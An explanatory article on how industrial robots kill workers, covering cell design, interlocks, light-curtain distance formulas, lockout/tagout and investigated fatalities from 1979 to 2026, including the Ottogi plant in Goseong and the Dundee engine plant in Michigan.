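# Fatal accidents involving industrial robots: how they happen and how they are classified and investigated

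## What an industrial robot does and what it knows about people

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that a factory uses to weld, paint, stack or carry. These or similar machines have killed workers since at least 1979, when an employee died in the automated parts store of a Ford plant in Michigan. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* describes that death and another at a Japanese factory in 1981. Swedish and Japanese studies found that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming and maintenance, when people have reason to be within the arm's reach. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote for its inspectors, cites these studies. To understand how such deaths happen, readers need some idea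 of what the machine does in normal operation, what makes it stop and what makes it start again.

### The robot and its cell

The usual definition of an industrial robot comes from ISO 8373, the vocabulary standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2021), defines it as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" that is programmable in three or more axes, is fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform, and is used for automation in an industrial environment. A manipulator is a chain of segments that turn or slide against one another, together with the motors that drive them. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the draft of the next edition, changes the definition only to allow more than one manipulator.

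Under the standard, a robot includes the controller (the computer that runs the program and drives the motors) and the programming device, but not the tool at the end of the arm. A robot system is a robot combined with a tool, such as a gripper or a welding gun, the sensors that go with it and a program for the job. The distinction matters for accidents because a new arm has no task yet, and much of the danger depends on the task and where it is done, including the weight of the workpiece, the sharpness of the tool and any post beside the machine.

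Traditional industrial robots work in cells or cages, away from people, according to *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). A cell consists of the robot, the machines it serves and the guarding around them. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an early NIOSH warning, describes a die-casting line where a hydraulic robot lifted metal castings out of one machine and passed them to a trimmer. A safety rail ran around two sides of the robot, and the entry point in the rail had an interlock, a device that stops the machine when someone opens the entrance.

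The work envelope is all the space that any part of the robot can reach, including the gripper, whatever the gripper holds and the back end of the arm. On the die-casting line, the back end pinned the operator against a steel pole and killed him. NIOSH believes he thought he was safe there because the spot was outside the arm's working zone. The envelope is larger than the space the robot uses from day to day. Someone who has watched a robot for a month may not have seen all its movements, because OSHA warns that programs often contain movements that occur only rarely, and that one program can call another with different speeds and positions.

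Workers program most robots with a teach pendant, a hand-held control unit they use to move the arm to each position and store that position. They do this in manual mode, with the arm moving at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and often from inside the fence. The pendant usually carries an enabling device, a three-position switch that permits motion only while the worker holds it in the middle position, so the robot stops if a startled worker either lets go of the switch or squeezes it harder.

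### One cycle of the program

A robot's task program is a list of instructions for moving and for the actions that go with moving, such as closing a gripper. For a cell like the die-casting line, a simplified cycle would run like this:

1. The arm stands at a stored position outside the die-casting machine. The controller reads one input over and over: the signal that the die is open.
2. When that signal comes on, the controller looks up the next stored position, calculates how far each joint has to turn and drives the motors. Sensors in the joints measure the angles, and the controller corrects any difference.
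3. At the casting, the controller switches on the output that closes the gripper. It then checks a switch that shows whether the gripper holds a part.
4. If the switch is on, the arm carries the casting to the trimmer. The controller checks that the trimmer is empty, opens the gripper and sends the arm back to the start.

If one of these signals doesn't arrive, the program pauses and the arm stays still, perhaps with a fault light on, until the signal comes or somebody intervenes.

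The controller here works only with stored positions, joint angles and the on/off states of wires, none of which represents a person. A worker who leans into the path between the die and the trimmer changes none of those values, so the controller sends the motors the same commands it would send if the cell were empty. A camera installed to find parts on a conveyor adds only the positions of those parts. ISO requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy", which it explains as the ability to do intended tasks from current state and sensing without human intervention. That is a low standard, and the cycle above arguably meets it with a few switches. Some newer robots have sensors meant to detect people or to limit the force of a contact, but conventional robots do not.

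A conventional robot responds to a person only if their presence triggers a safety device that sends a stop signal. The device may be a switch on the gate, a light curtain across an opening, a pressure-sensitive mat or a laser scanner near the floor. The signal indicates only a condition such as "gate open" or "beam broken", and the controller receives the same "gate closed" signal whether the cell is empty or someone has climbed over the rail into it. NIOSH found that the operator in the 1984 accident had apparently gone over, through or around the rail while the robot was running, and that the system had no other working device to sense him.

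### Four ways of standing still

A motionless robot may be in any of four states, which differ in what would set the arm moving. They are hard to tell apart from outside the fence.

| State | Energy | What sets the robot moving |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an input | On | The expected signal, from a sensor or another machine |
| Paused, or on "hold" | On | A command at the control panel or pendant |
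| Stopped by a safety device | Supply still connected; motor power on or off, depending on the stop | Clearing the device, usually followed by a restart command |
| Locked off | Cut off, with stored energy released | Nothing, until the worker removes the lock and someone restores power |

A waiting robot is still running its program, and the next step may be a fast movement. In one accident described in OSHA's manual, a worker from a service company cleaned the reflector of a photobeam while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor gave its signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker without anyone having pressed a start button.

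In a 1984 alert, NIOSH told supervisors to let nobody into a robot's operating area unless the robot was on "hold", powered down or at reduced speed. But a hold is a command to the controller to pause the robot, and another command cancels it. Whoever gives that second command may be at a panel with no view of the far side of the cell.

The ISO draft describes a protective stop as one that halts motion for safeguarding and keeps the program logic, so the robot can resume where it left off. In one type, which OSHA calls a safety-rated monitored stop, the motors stay powered and the robot may restart by itself once sensors find the space clear. This design is legitimate if the sensors cover the whole space continuously. But if the cell's only sensor is a switch on the gate, the stop lasts only while the gate is open and nobody overrides it, so a colleague who shuts the gate removes the protection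 of the person inside.

A common interlock is a switch on a gate or guard, wired so that the robot can run only while the gate is closed. Opening the gate breaks the circuit and stops hazardous motion. In a properly designed cell, closing the gate does not restart the robot; someone has to press a restart button, ideally from a place where the whole cell is in view. Interlocks suit the short, frequent visits of production work, but they are not enough for repairs. *OSHA question* (2000), in the trade magazine ISHN, explains that US rules accept an interlocked guard in place of lockout only for minor servicing during normal production, which does not include maintenance or replacing parts.

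Lockout/tagout gives the worker at risk control of a machine's energy. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the US rule, sets out the steps in a fixed order. The worker identifies the machine's energy sources, shuts the machine down, and operates a device that physically blocks the energy, such as a circuit breaker, disconnect switch or valve. The worker then puts a lock on that device that identifies who applied it, releases or restrains any stored energy, and verifies that the machine is isolated from its energy before starting work. A tag warns others not to restore the energy but does not physically prevent them from doing so. Push buttons and selector switches do not count as isolating devices because they act only on the control circuit, so neither the hold button nor the emergency stop qualifies.

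The steps about stored energy are needed because a robot seldom runs on only one source of energy. Most arms are electric, but grippers often run on compressed air at 80 to 90 pounds per square inch, and a loss of hydraulic pressure can let an arm drop. A worker who opens only the robot's electrical breaker may still be under a raised arm and next to a gripper that can close and a trimmer that somebody else can start.

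The rule names "unjamming" as servicing, so clearing a stuck part can fall under it. During normal production, however, it applies only where a worker has to remove or bypass a guard or put part of the body into a danger zone. Even there, it exempts minor jobs that are routine, repetitive and integral to production, provided that other measures protect the worker effectively. Some work also needs the robot powered, such as teaching it a new position or watching a fault recur. For that work, OSHA allows people inside the fence with the robot in manual mode, at reduced speed and under an enabling device. This lowers the risk a good deal, but the robot still has power, and the worker's protection depends on the right mode, a working switch and nobody else having control. Of the four states in the table, only the locked-off robot is safe to work on without such conditions.

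It is uncertain how long the rule will prohibit using control circuits in place of physical isolation. OSHA (2019) asked for evidence on whether control-circuit devices might now be at least as safe in some circumstances, and cited new robotics technology as one reason to reconsider.

### Who controls what

Several firms have usually contributed to a robot cell before a worker enters it. The manufacturer builds the arm and controller, decides which safety functions they offer and writes the manual. It may not know what the arm will be used for. The American National Standards Institute's article *ISO 10218-1:2025* introduces the part of the safety standard that applies at this stage, which covers the robot alone. A second part covers complete cells.

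The integrator turns the arm into a working cell by choosing the gripper, placing the robot among the other machines, designing the fence and gates, and deciding which signal stops which machine. OSHA also makes the integrator responsible for ensuring that a risk assessment is complete before the cell goes into service. This is a task-by-task study of what could hurt someone and how badly, and it should identify hazards like the steel pole on the die-casting line.

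The employer runs the cell afterwards. It decides who may enter and with what training, whether workers have time to lock out the equipment, and whether a broken gate switch is repaired or bypassed with wire. OSHA tells employers to verify the safeguards themselves rather than just trust the integrator. Some employers integrate their own robots and so hold both roles. A contractor sends its people into a cell that belongs to someone else. It controls their training and methods but has little say over the fence layout or who is at the panel.

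OSHA's manual assigns safe design first to the manufacturer and the integrator, and assigns procedures, supervision, training and protective equipment to the employer. It ranks procedures and protective equipment as the least effective measures. So the employer, the firm present on the day of an accident, often has the least effective means of preventing it, although US law makes the employer responsible for keeping the workplace safe.

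### Built to harm, broken, or working as programmed

"A robot killed him" can describe very different events. A landmine is designed to kill when a person comes near, but an industrial robot has no such function.

A malfunctioning robot makes a movement that its program does not call for. OSHA lists several causes, including software errors, electromagnetic interference and a failed component that changes the arm's speed. OSHA considers the arm itself unlikely to break down as long as the owner maintains it and operates it within its specifications.

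A robot can also carry out its program correctly while someone is in the way. OSHA slides on robot safety describe a case in which a robot completed an automated cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail. The photobeam accident is another example. Dirt on a reflector that halts a cell is a kind of fault, but the restart after cleaning is what the program prescribes. A layout that lets a person reach a moving arm without stopping it is defective, even if every component works and the robot follows its program.

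Accident reports tend to call the movement that hurt someone "unexpected". This means that the worker did not foresee it, though the robot may have been working correctly. OSHA's manual describes an accident in which the robot "functioned as integrated, but the motion was unexpected", and lists the worker's not knowing the program as one possible cause.

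## How a robot kills a worker, from stoppage to restart

In a typical fatal accident, the robot has stopped because a part has jammed or a sensor has given a wrong reading, and a worker enters the cell to fix the problem. The arm is not moving, but it still has power. Then something lets the program resume, and the arm hits the worker and pins them against a machine, a post or the floor. Nobody may notice for some time, and rescuers may not be able to move the arm off the worker.

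*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 such deaths. The records mention maintenance in 24 of them, and in 32 the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power. Not every death follows the whole sequence from stoppage to restart. In one of the cases below, the robot had never stopped, and in another, the victim had asked for the restart.

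### Going in with the power on

The jobs that bring people into a cell are often small. In the records Layne read that described the maintenance, workers were usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A proper lockout may take longer than the job itself, which tempts workers to skip it.

The surest way to prevent a death at this stage is to remove the worker's reason for going inside the fence, by fixing a recurring fault or mounting a sensor where someone can clean it from outside. In a case that Michigan State University investigated, a transfer robot, which moves parts between stations, killed a man kneeling in front of a storage rack. His coworkers said the robot had "issues" when its sensors failed to detect a part on that rack. If that was why he went in, the plant could have fixed a known fault beforehand.

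The fence and its interlocks, which should stop the robot when someone enters, are the next chance to prevent a death. At a fertiliser factory in Western Australia, they did not reliably stop a robot palletiser (a robot that stacks goods on pallets). According to WorkSafe WA's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), someone had added a gate after the robot went into service, and a gap in the fence let people squeeze through without setting off any safety device. The operator who died went in while the robot still had power.

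A working safety fence stops the robot but does not necessarily keep it stopped. The man at the storage rack seems to have used a gate that should have tripped two light curtains and shut down the cells. The gate had a key that workers could padlock, but he had not put his lock on it. When his coworkers found him, the gate was closed, the key was back in its slot and the cell was in automatic mode. A padlock would presumably have kept the key out of the slot, and the cell out of automatic mode, while he was inside.

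### A colleague restarts the cell

On 2 December 2024, an 18-year-old went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor. The sensors at the entrance stopped the robot as designed. According to *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a post on the workplace-safety site SAFTENG, a coworker then reset the machine from the control panel without knowing that anyone was still inside.

Much the same thing happened on 21 September 2026 at the Ottogi SF food plant in Goseong, South Korea. Two workers had gone into the work area to check a fault in a robot palletiser. When they had finished, one came out, believed the other had too, and pressed the reset button. The robot started up and caught the second man between its arm and a pallet. He was in his forties and worked for a contractor, and he died in hospital four days later. Ottogi, which owns the plant, described the accident in a stock-exchange disclosure,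 which NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) reported.

The Seoul daily 서울신문 reported a police account that differs slightly from this one. 이, a reporter at the same paper, also described the account Ottogi gave the press, which differs a little from the disclosure.

| | Police | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 11:45 | About 11:59 |
| The robot's job | Detecting products and pressing them for packing | Stacking products on pallets |
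| What the man was doing | Inspecting the robot from underneath | Tidying products on a pallet (press account) |
| What the arm pinned him against | The floor | A pallet |
| Who restarted the robot | A colleague in their fifties, who thought he was out | A colleague, in the disclosure; nobody in particular, in the press account |

The fourteen minutes probably matter little compared with what the man was doing. If he was under the arm inspecting it, the robot restarted during the job both men had gone in to do. If he was tidying the pallet, the inspection was over and he had stayed behind, perhaps without his colleague's knowledge. Both versions can be partly right. 세계일보's *오뚜기 자회사 공장서 40대 근로자 압착사…“조사 적극 협조* combined them. In its account, the men went in together to look at a fault that arose during a stacking test, one left, and the other was tidying the pallet when the robot restarted.

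The last row of the table matters for assigning blame. The disclosure describes one worker's mistake. In the press account, the workers moved out of the area and no check revealed the man inside before the restart, which raises the question of whether anyone was in charge of clearing the cell and counting people out.

Later findings have moved attention further away from the person at the button. *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (최, 2026), published by the regional broadcaster KNN on 30 September, reported that the labour ministry had found no lockout or tagging at the site. The dead man normally drove a forklift, and his job did not involve maintaining robots. The police and the ministry were still investigating how he came to be working on the robot and whether the company had assigned a supervisor. The police had described their sequence of events only as presumed.

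If the ministry is right about the lockout, the colleague's mistake need not have killed anyone. Each man should have had his own lock on the power supply, so that the first one out could not start the robot until the other had removed his lock too. Looking around the cell before pressing reset would also have helped, but a man may be hidden under the robot's arm or behind a stack of boxes, and a lock protects him even then. He must first have been given a lock and taught to use it, which is less likely for a forklift driver than for a mechanic.

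### A sensor trips or clears

A waiting robot needs no colleague at the panel. It needs its signal, and a person can supply that by accident.

A 23-year-old machine operator died at a Nebraska meat-packing plant at about 2:30 in the morning on 8 June 1999. NIOSH's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* describes the investigation by FACE, a US programme that studies selected work deaths to prevent others. The plant stored boxed meat in a large carousel. Conveyors brought the boxes to the carousel, where a computer-controlled platform moved up and down to collect each box and load it. The report calls the platform robotic, though it was closer to a lift than to a robot arm.

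A mechanic was repairing an outbound conveyor on the upper level. The young man, who operated the carousel and had been with the company for two months, came up to watch. Apparently to get a better view, he stepped onto the inbound conveyor just below. Boxes on that conveyor triggered a pickup by breaking a light beam near its end. His foot broke the beam, and the platform came down 10 to 15 feet and crushed his skull.

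The mechanic had switched off the conveyor he was working on, but he had not locked out the carousel, as the lockout procedure posted on the conveyor also required. Locking out the carousel would have cut the power to the platform. The company gave lockout training with a hands-on demonstration and a written test, and it had a record of enforcing its penalty for breaking the rule, which was dismissal. The usual explanations, ignorance and lax discipline, therefore do not fit well. The conveyor's switch was beside the mechanic and the carousel's was a floor below, which may be part of the reason he did not lock out the carousel, although NIOSH does not draw that conclusion.

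The victim had no part in the repair, so lockout would have had to protect someone the mechanic wasn't thinking about. The investigator therefore also suggested keeping onlookers away from maintenance and putting a grate around the platform, with a gate that cuts the power when it opens. The company had installed a grate by the time the report came out.

The operator at the Australian fertiliser factory also set off a light sensor by accident, and the arm trapped him against the steel rollers of the station where it picked up loads.

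Clearing a sensor can have the same effect, as it did for the worker who cleaned the photobeam reflector. MN FACE's *Worker Dies After Being Crushed By A Soft Drink Palletizer Lift* (1996) describes a palletiser in Minnesota that shut down whenever something broke one of its light beams. This conveyor-and-lift machine had no robot arm, but it restarted by the same logic. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* covers what appears to be the same death. A worker went in through the one opening without an interlock to clear a photoelectric cell. While he was clearing the jam, the computer tried to reset its cycle and the lift came down on him.

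A worker in that position starts the machine by doing the repair properly. Lockout prevents this restart as well. So does a control system that keeps the machine stopped after the sensor clears until somebody outside the cell gives a separate command, though this reintroduces the risk that a colleague will give the command too early.

### The machine runs its normal cycle

A robot waiting between movements looks as if it has stopped. On 19 January 2001, a 29-year-old who changed moulds at a Michigan plastics company clocked out and went back to an injection-moulding machine he had set up a few days earlier. The machine squeezed molten plastic into a mould, let it cool, and opened. A robot running along a frame on top then reached in, took out the part and dropped it on a conveyor. Each cycle lasted about 50 seconds. After each delivery, the robot returned to a home position partway along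 the frame and waited there until the next part was ready.

*Mold Setter's Head Struck By a Cycling Single-side Gantry Robot*, a report by MIFACE, Michigan's branch of the FACE programme, uses footage from process-monitoring cameras to trace the mould setter's last minute or so. He climbed the steps to the operator's platform while the mould was closed. When it opened, he looked in through the closed gate for about 12 seconds. He left as the mould shut again. About 20 seconds later he was on top of the machine, about 15 feet above the floor, with his head between the robot and its frame. The robot moved to fetch the next part, hit the right side of his head and crushed it against an upright of the frame.

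The accident involved no fault and no restart. Opening the gate the worker looked through would have stopped the robot, because the company had wired the two together, but there was no gate on top of the machine. The company had added the robot six to eight months earlier without doing a risk assessment and had left the space it travelled through unguarded. It had told employees to stay away from that side of the machine while the machine was running, and there was no ladder up to the place where he died. Either a barrier around the robot's path or a sensor that stopped the robot when someone came within its reach would have prevented his death.

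Why he went up there is uncertain. A coworker had reminded him that afternoon to return some borrowed tools, and the report suggests he was looking for them. Two years later MIFACE added a note saying this was only speculation.

### The worker stays to watch

Some repairs can't be checked with the power off. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, describes one such case in *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, a summary based only on an OSHA record. On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old employee in the United States entered a cell with three robots to find a fault and adjusted a sensor. The employee wanted to watch the robots move to confirm that the problem was gone, and told the operator to restart the equipment. The robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third, the employee entered one robot's pod. The robot came down, struck the employee's head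 and pushed it onto a jig (a fixture that holds parts in position), where a probe pierced the skull.

The summary leaves out where the employee stood for the first two cycles and why they went closer in the third. Two good cycles may have reassured them, or something in the pod may have needed a better look. This failure was different from the one in Goseong because the operator had restarted the robots at the employee's own request. A personal lock could have protected the employee during the adjustment, but it would have had to come off for the test.

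Watching from outside the fence could have protected the employee during the test. If the job required someone close by, the alternative was to run the robot slowly in manual mode, with that person holding an enabling device. Both take more time than standing near a robot that has just run twice without a problem.

The victim may be the one who starts the robot. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* on a 1994 death describes a man who was holding the robot's controls while adjusting a machine tool for a different wheel size. He apparently activated the robot as he bent over to check the settings. It came in to collect the wheel and crushed him against it. Leaving the controls outside the machine would have prevented this, and locking out the robot would have kept the controls from starting it.

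### What the arm does to the body

A moving arm injures people by hitting them, by crushing them against something or by pressing on them for a long time. Often it does more than one of these. How bad the blow is depends mostly on the energy of the moving mass, which is half the mass multiplied by the square of the speed:

E = ½ × m × v²

The figures in the Nebraska report allow a rough calculation. The platform weighed about 300 pounds, or 136 kilograms. The report does not give its speed, so take 2 metres per second, a brisk walk:

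½ × 136 kg × (2 m/s)² = 272 joules

That is the energy of the same 300 pounds dropped from about 20 centimetres. If the platform had fallen freely through the whole 10 to 15 feet, it would have had about 4,100 to 6,100 joules at the bottom, but a drive normally controls the descent of a platform like this, so the actual energy was probably far lower. The energy of an arm is harder to calculate, because the parts near the base move more slowly than the gripper.

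The severity of the injury depends greatly on whether the body can move away. An adult head weighs around 4.5 kilograms. If the platform hits a head that is free to move, it knocks the head along at nearly its own speed, and only about 9 joules go into deforming bone and tissue. (This ignores the neck, which makes matters worse.) If a conveyor stops the head from moving away, nearly all of the 272 joules may go into deforming it, about thirty times as much. If head and platform come to rest within 2 centimetres, the average force is 272 ÷ 0.02, or 13,600 newtons, about the weight of a small car.

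The solid object was the conveyor in Nebraska, the robot's own frame in Michigan, and the jig in the 2018 case, where the jig's probe concentrated the force on one small spot. Leaving enough room between a robot's reach and the nearest post or machine prevents the worker from being trapped, though the robot may still hit them.

Slowing the robot down greatly reduces the energy of an impact but does much less to prevent crushing. At 250 millimetres per second, the usual limit in manual mode, the same platform has just over 4 joules of kinetic energy, one sixty-fourth of what it has at 2 metres per second. But a platform resting on a person presses with its full weight, about 1,330 newtons, however slowly it came down.

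A motorized arm can press with more force than its own weight. When a person's body keeps the joints from reaching their programmed angles, the motors keep pushing until they reach their limit or the controller detects a fault and cuts them off. In the 1984 die-casting death, according to CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), the robot stalled against the operator and kept applying pressure.

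Steady pressure on the chest can kill by asphyxia without breaking anything. A person has to expand the ribcage to breathe in, and someone pinned between a robot arm and a post may be unable to do so even with a clear airway. They lose consciousness and then their heart stops. A force that would do little harm in a brief knock can cause asphyxia if it lasts for minutes.

Some victims survive the crushing and die later. The man in Goseong had surgery for a burst fracture of the lower spine, in which a vertebra breaks apart under compression. Ottogi said he developed sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, and acute kidney failure during treatment.

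### Getting the worker out

The worker killed in Michigan in 1979 lay undiscovered for 30 minutes while the robot kept working, as Layne notes. In 1984, the operator entered the robot's working area at about 1:00 pm, according to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, and someone found him at about 1:15, according to CDC. People who work alone in automated cells can easily go unseen, partly because automation is meant to reduce the number of people nearby. A second person watching from outside with a hand near the emergency stop shortens the delay in discovery to seconds.

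Coworkers who find a trapped worker may struggle to free him. At the Michigan storage rack, an alarm sounded and coworkers came, but they couldn't move the robot off him with a teach pendant. In Nebraska, the mechanic ran down to the lower level to cut the power, then couldn't get the platform to go back up. His colleagues tried to lift it by hand but couldn't. Finally they switched the main controls off and on again, and the platform rose. They tried to hold on to the victim, but he fell about 15 feet to a concrete floor. The coroner thought he was most likely dead before he fell.

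Cutting the power prevents another movement, but it may not free a trapped worker. Many robots have brakes that clamp the joints when the power goes off. The brakes keep the arm from dropping, but they also hold it against anyone underneath. Rescuers need to know how to release the brakes or back the arm away, and how the arm will move when they try. This knowledge can determine whether someone pinned by the chest survives, although it would have made no difference to the man in Nebraska if the coroner was right.

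## Safeguards and how they fail

A fenced robot cell normally has several safeguards, because each one protects against only some of the dangers. Some keep people away from a moving arm, and others protect people who have to enter the cell. Only a few respond to a person's body.

| Safeguard | What it responds to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | Nothing | Keeps people out of the arm's reach |
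| Interlocked gate | The gate opening | Stops the robot and prevents a restart while the gate is open |
| Light curtain or laser scanner | An object in its beams or in the scanned area | Stops the robot |
| Reset button | Someone pressing it | Clears the stop so that the robot can start again |
| Emergency stop | Someone pressing it | Stops the robot and usually the machines around it |
| Reduced speed in manual mode | The mode switch and the enabling device | Limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second and stops it if the worker lets go or squeezes hard |
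| Lockout/tagout | Nothing; the worker applies it | Keeps the energy off until the worker removes the lock |

### Fences and gates

A fence protects people as long as they can't climb over it, squeeze through it or reach the robot's arm through its bars. It has no sensor to detect people, so the robot keeps running when someone gets past it. In 1981, a robot behind a safety fence killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but according to Hackaday, he jumped over it and accidentally started the robot, and the arm crushed him. His colleagues didn't know how to use the controls, or that opening the fence would still have switched the robot off.

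Every fence also needs openings where parts go in and out. At a palletiser, a light curtain often covers the opening where loaded pallets leave. Designers add sensors that briefly switch the curtain off as a pallet passes, so that the pallet doesn't stop the robot. This is called muting. Someone can then walk in beside a pallet without stopping the robot. Designers make this harder by leaving no room beside the load and by muting the curtain only if the sensors trip in a set order.

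On a long production line, the cell may be divided into zones so that one robot can stop for a worker while the others carry on. This works only if the neighbouring robots can't reach into the stopped zone. Wanda Holbrook died at a Michigan plant in 2015. Her husband's lawsuit, quoted by Courthouse News, alleged that she was in section 140 or 150 of the cell when a robot from section 130 came in and crushed her head between the hitch assembly it was trying to put down and another already in the fixture.

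People usually defeat an interlocked gate by making its switch behave as if the gate were shut. Many switches work with a matching part on the gate, such as a metal tongue or a magnet. A worker can put a spare one in the switch and leave the gate open, or an electrician can bridge the contacts with a wire. Designers often give the switch two separate circuits and have the control system compare them to detect a broken wire or a stuck contact. The comparison doesn't detect a spare tongue, because both circuits then carry the signal for a closed gate.

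### How far away a light curtain has to be

A light curtain is a row of parallel beams between two posts, and it sends a stop signal when something blocks a beam. A laser scanner sweeps one beam across an area, usually just above the floor. Both have blind spots. A scanner at shin height doesn't detect someone who has climbed onto a conveyor, and a fixture on the floor can hide a person kneeling behind it.

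Either device is of little use if it is too close to the robot, because an arm takes time to stop. The traditional formula for the minimum distance is:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches. T is the total time from the moment the person trips the device until the arm is still, so it includes the response time of the device and the controls. C is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can get past the device before it responds. The current edition of ISO 13855, the ISO standard on where to place safeguards, dates from 2024 and splits C in two:

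S = K × T + DDS + Z

DDS is the reaching distance for the type of device, and Z is a supplement for such things as measurement error in the device.

Take a curtain that detects any object at least 30 millimetres thick. Suppose that the curtain responds in 0.02 seconds, the control system takes another 0.03 and the robot needs 0.45 to stop, which makes T half a second. For a curtain this fine, the reaching distance is 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 millimetres. Suppose also that Z is zero. The calculation starts with the speed of a hand, 2,000 millimetres per second:

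2,000 × 0.5 + 128 = 1,128 mm

Since the answer is more than 500 millimetres, the designer may repeat the calculation with a walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second, as long as the new answer isn't below 500:

1,600 × 0.5 + 128 = 928 mm

The curtain therefore has to be at least 93 centimetres from the nearest point where the arm could hit someone. A floor scanner needs a reaching distance of roughly a metre instead of 128 millimetres, because it detects a walking person's shins, and their hands can be well ahead of them.

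The distance is adequate only if the stopping time used to calculate it is still accurate. Worn brakes, a heavier gripper or a faster program can all lengthen that time. If the stopping time of the robot in the example rises to 0.65 seconds, the curtain should be 320 millimetres further out. If nobody moves it, someone walking in at the assumed speed reaches the danger point about 0.2 seconds before the arm stops. A quick test won't reveal the problem, because the curtain still trips and the robot still stops, so the employer has to measure how long the stop takes.

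Moving the light curtain further out can leave a person undetected after they have passed through it. A gap of 93 centimetres is wide enough for someone to stand between the curtain and the robot without blocking the beams.

### The person already inside

The distance formula assumes that the person starts outside the curtain and the robot has time to stop before they arrive. It offers nothing to somebody who is already inside when the robot starts. The sequence is short:

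1. A worker steps through the curtain. The control system stops the robot and holds it stopped.
2. The worker moves further in, and the beams are clear again. The robot stays still only because nobody has pressed reset.
3. Someone presses reset. Every signal now matches that of an empty cell, and a start command will work.

An arm moving towards a worker half a metre away at an average of 2 metres per second reaches them in a quarter of a second. A gate switch has the same weakness once someone has shut the gate.

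Counting beam interruptions wouldn't solve this, because the count would be two whether one person had entered and left or two people had entered and were still inside. Sensors that register direction would distinguish these cases, but they could still count two people walking side by side as one.

The reset button should be outside the cell, where a person inside can't reach it, and whoever presses it should be able to see the whole space. Pressing it should only clear the stop, and starting the robot should require a separate command. In practice, firms add machines and stacks of goods that block the view, or put a second reset on a panel round the corner. Even a good view doesn't help if the person at the button assumes that everyone has left, as the colleague at the Ottogi plant in Goseong apparently did.

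Some cells have a second reset button inside, near the exit. The last person out presses it, then has a few seconds to leave and press the one outside. This forces someone to go in and look around, but if two people went in together, the first to leave can press both buttons while the other is still inside. A warning siren before each start gives people time to escape if they hear it and aren't lying under a machine. A scanner or pressure mat covering the cell floor is better because it can block the restart for as long as it detects someone.

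### Controls that somebody has to use

An emergency stop helps only if someone notices the danger and can reach the button in time. The buttons are usually on the control panels and the teach pendant, so a worker without a pendant may have none within reach, and a worker pinned by the chest may be unable to move an arm towards one. A button that stops only the robot may also not help a worker caught by the conveyor or a neighbouring lift.

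Reduced speed in manual mode gives a worker inside the fence more time to get out of the way. The enabling device lets the robot move only while its switch is held in the middle position, but workers can defeat it by taping or tying the switch there. The device also protects mainly the person holding it. Unless the employer provides a second device, a colleague on the far side of the arm has to rely on the holder to stop the robot, and the holder may be watching the gripper.

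The speed limit applies to the robot in manual mode, but other equipment in the cell may remain in automatic. Names such as "test" or "dry run" do not indicate whether the limit applies. A dry run usually means running the program without parts, and the motors may be live and the movements fast, depending on how the integrator set up the machine.

### When lockout fails

Lockout can fail even when a worker uses it. They may lock out the machine they are repairing while another machine can still reach them. They may also lock the wrong switch because a label is out of date. The last step of the procedure is to try to start the machine before touching it. This catches a wrongly locked switch, but only if the worker tries every machine that could reach them.

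The employer also has to keep the system working between repairs. After Nicholas Acker died in a conveyor at a Michigan postal centre in November 2025, OSHA cited the Postal Service for several failures. CBS News' *USPS fined amid investigation into worker's death at Michigan distribution center* (2026) reported that the Postal Service had not inspected its conveyors at least annually or trained all the authorised repair workers in lockout. OSHA also found that maintenance workers had no group lockout device, which lets every member of a crew put a padlock on the same shutdown, and that the Postal Service had not followed procedures for shift changes, when one crew takes off its locks and the next puts its own on. A crew repairing a robot needs the same safeguards.

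### The death of Ronald Adams at Dundee

Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old machine repairman, died on 7 April 2025 after an accident at an engine plant in Dundee, Michigan, owned by the carmaker Stellantis. The sheriff's office said the call came at around 1:25 a.m., according to The Blade's *Employee killed in workplace accident at Dundee Engine Plant* (2025). Adams was repairing a large industrial washer for engine parts. An overhead machine, which some accounts call a robotic arm and others a gantry, carried parts to and from the washer.

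The Detroit News obtained papers from the lawsuit that Adams's widow, Shamenia Stewart-Adams, later filed. *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, an article in the Serbian newspaper Novosti, relayed their contents. Two colleagues had left Adams working alone while they took a break. A few minutes later one of them returned and found him pinned between the arm and a conveyor. They called the emergency services and a plant electrician to raise the arm. A forensic examiner found that he had died of crushing injuries and traumatic asphyxia.

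How Adams came to be within reach of a live machine is in dispute. His estate's lawsuit alleges that the plant lacked proper guards and safe working procedures. Its main claim is that somebody had "electronically bypassed" a safety mechanism on the washer with a special key. The estate says this let Adams work on the washer although the arm was not in a safe mode. ClubAlfa's *Corporate safety mantras fail*, an article on a car-enthusiast site, says the court filings "reveal" the bypass, but the filings only allege it. The estate's lawyer told the Detroit News that there was no evidence that Adams himself had used the key.

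According to the court papers, a worker also reported two days before the accident that the system had moved while in test mode. In the weeks after the death, unnamed workers had told the World Socialist Web Site (2025) that the gantry had moved unexpectedly at least twice during dry runs. They blamed a programming change that left it live when operators expected it to be off. The site belongs to a socialist political movement that has campaigned over the case, so its anonymous accounts need more caution than the report in the court papers.

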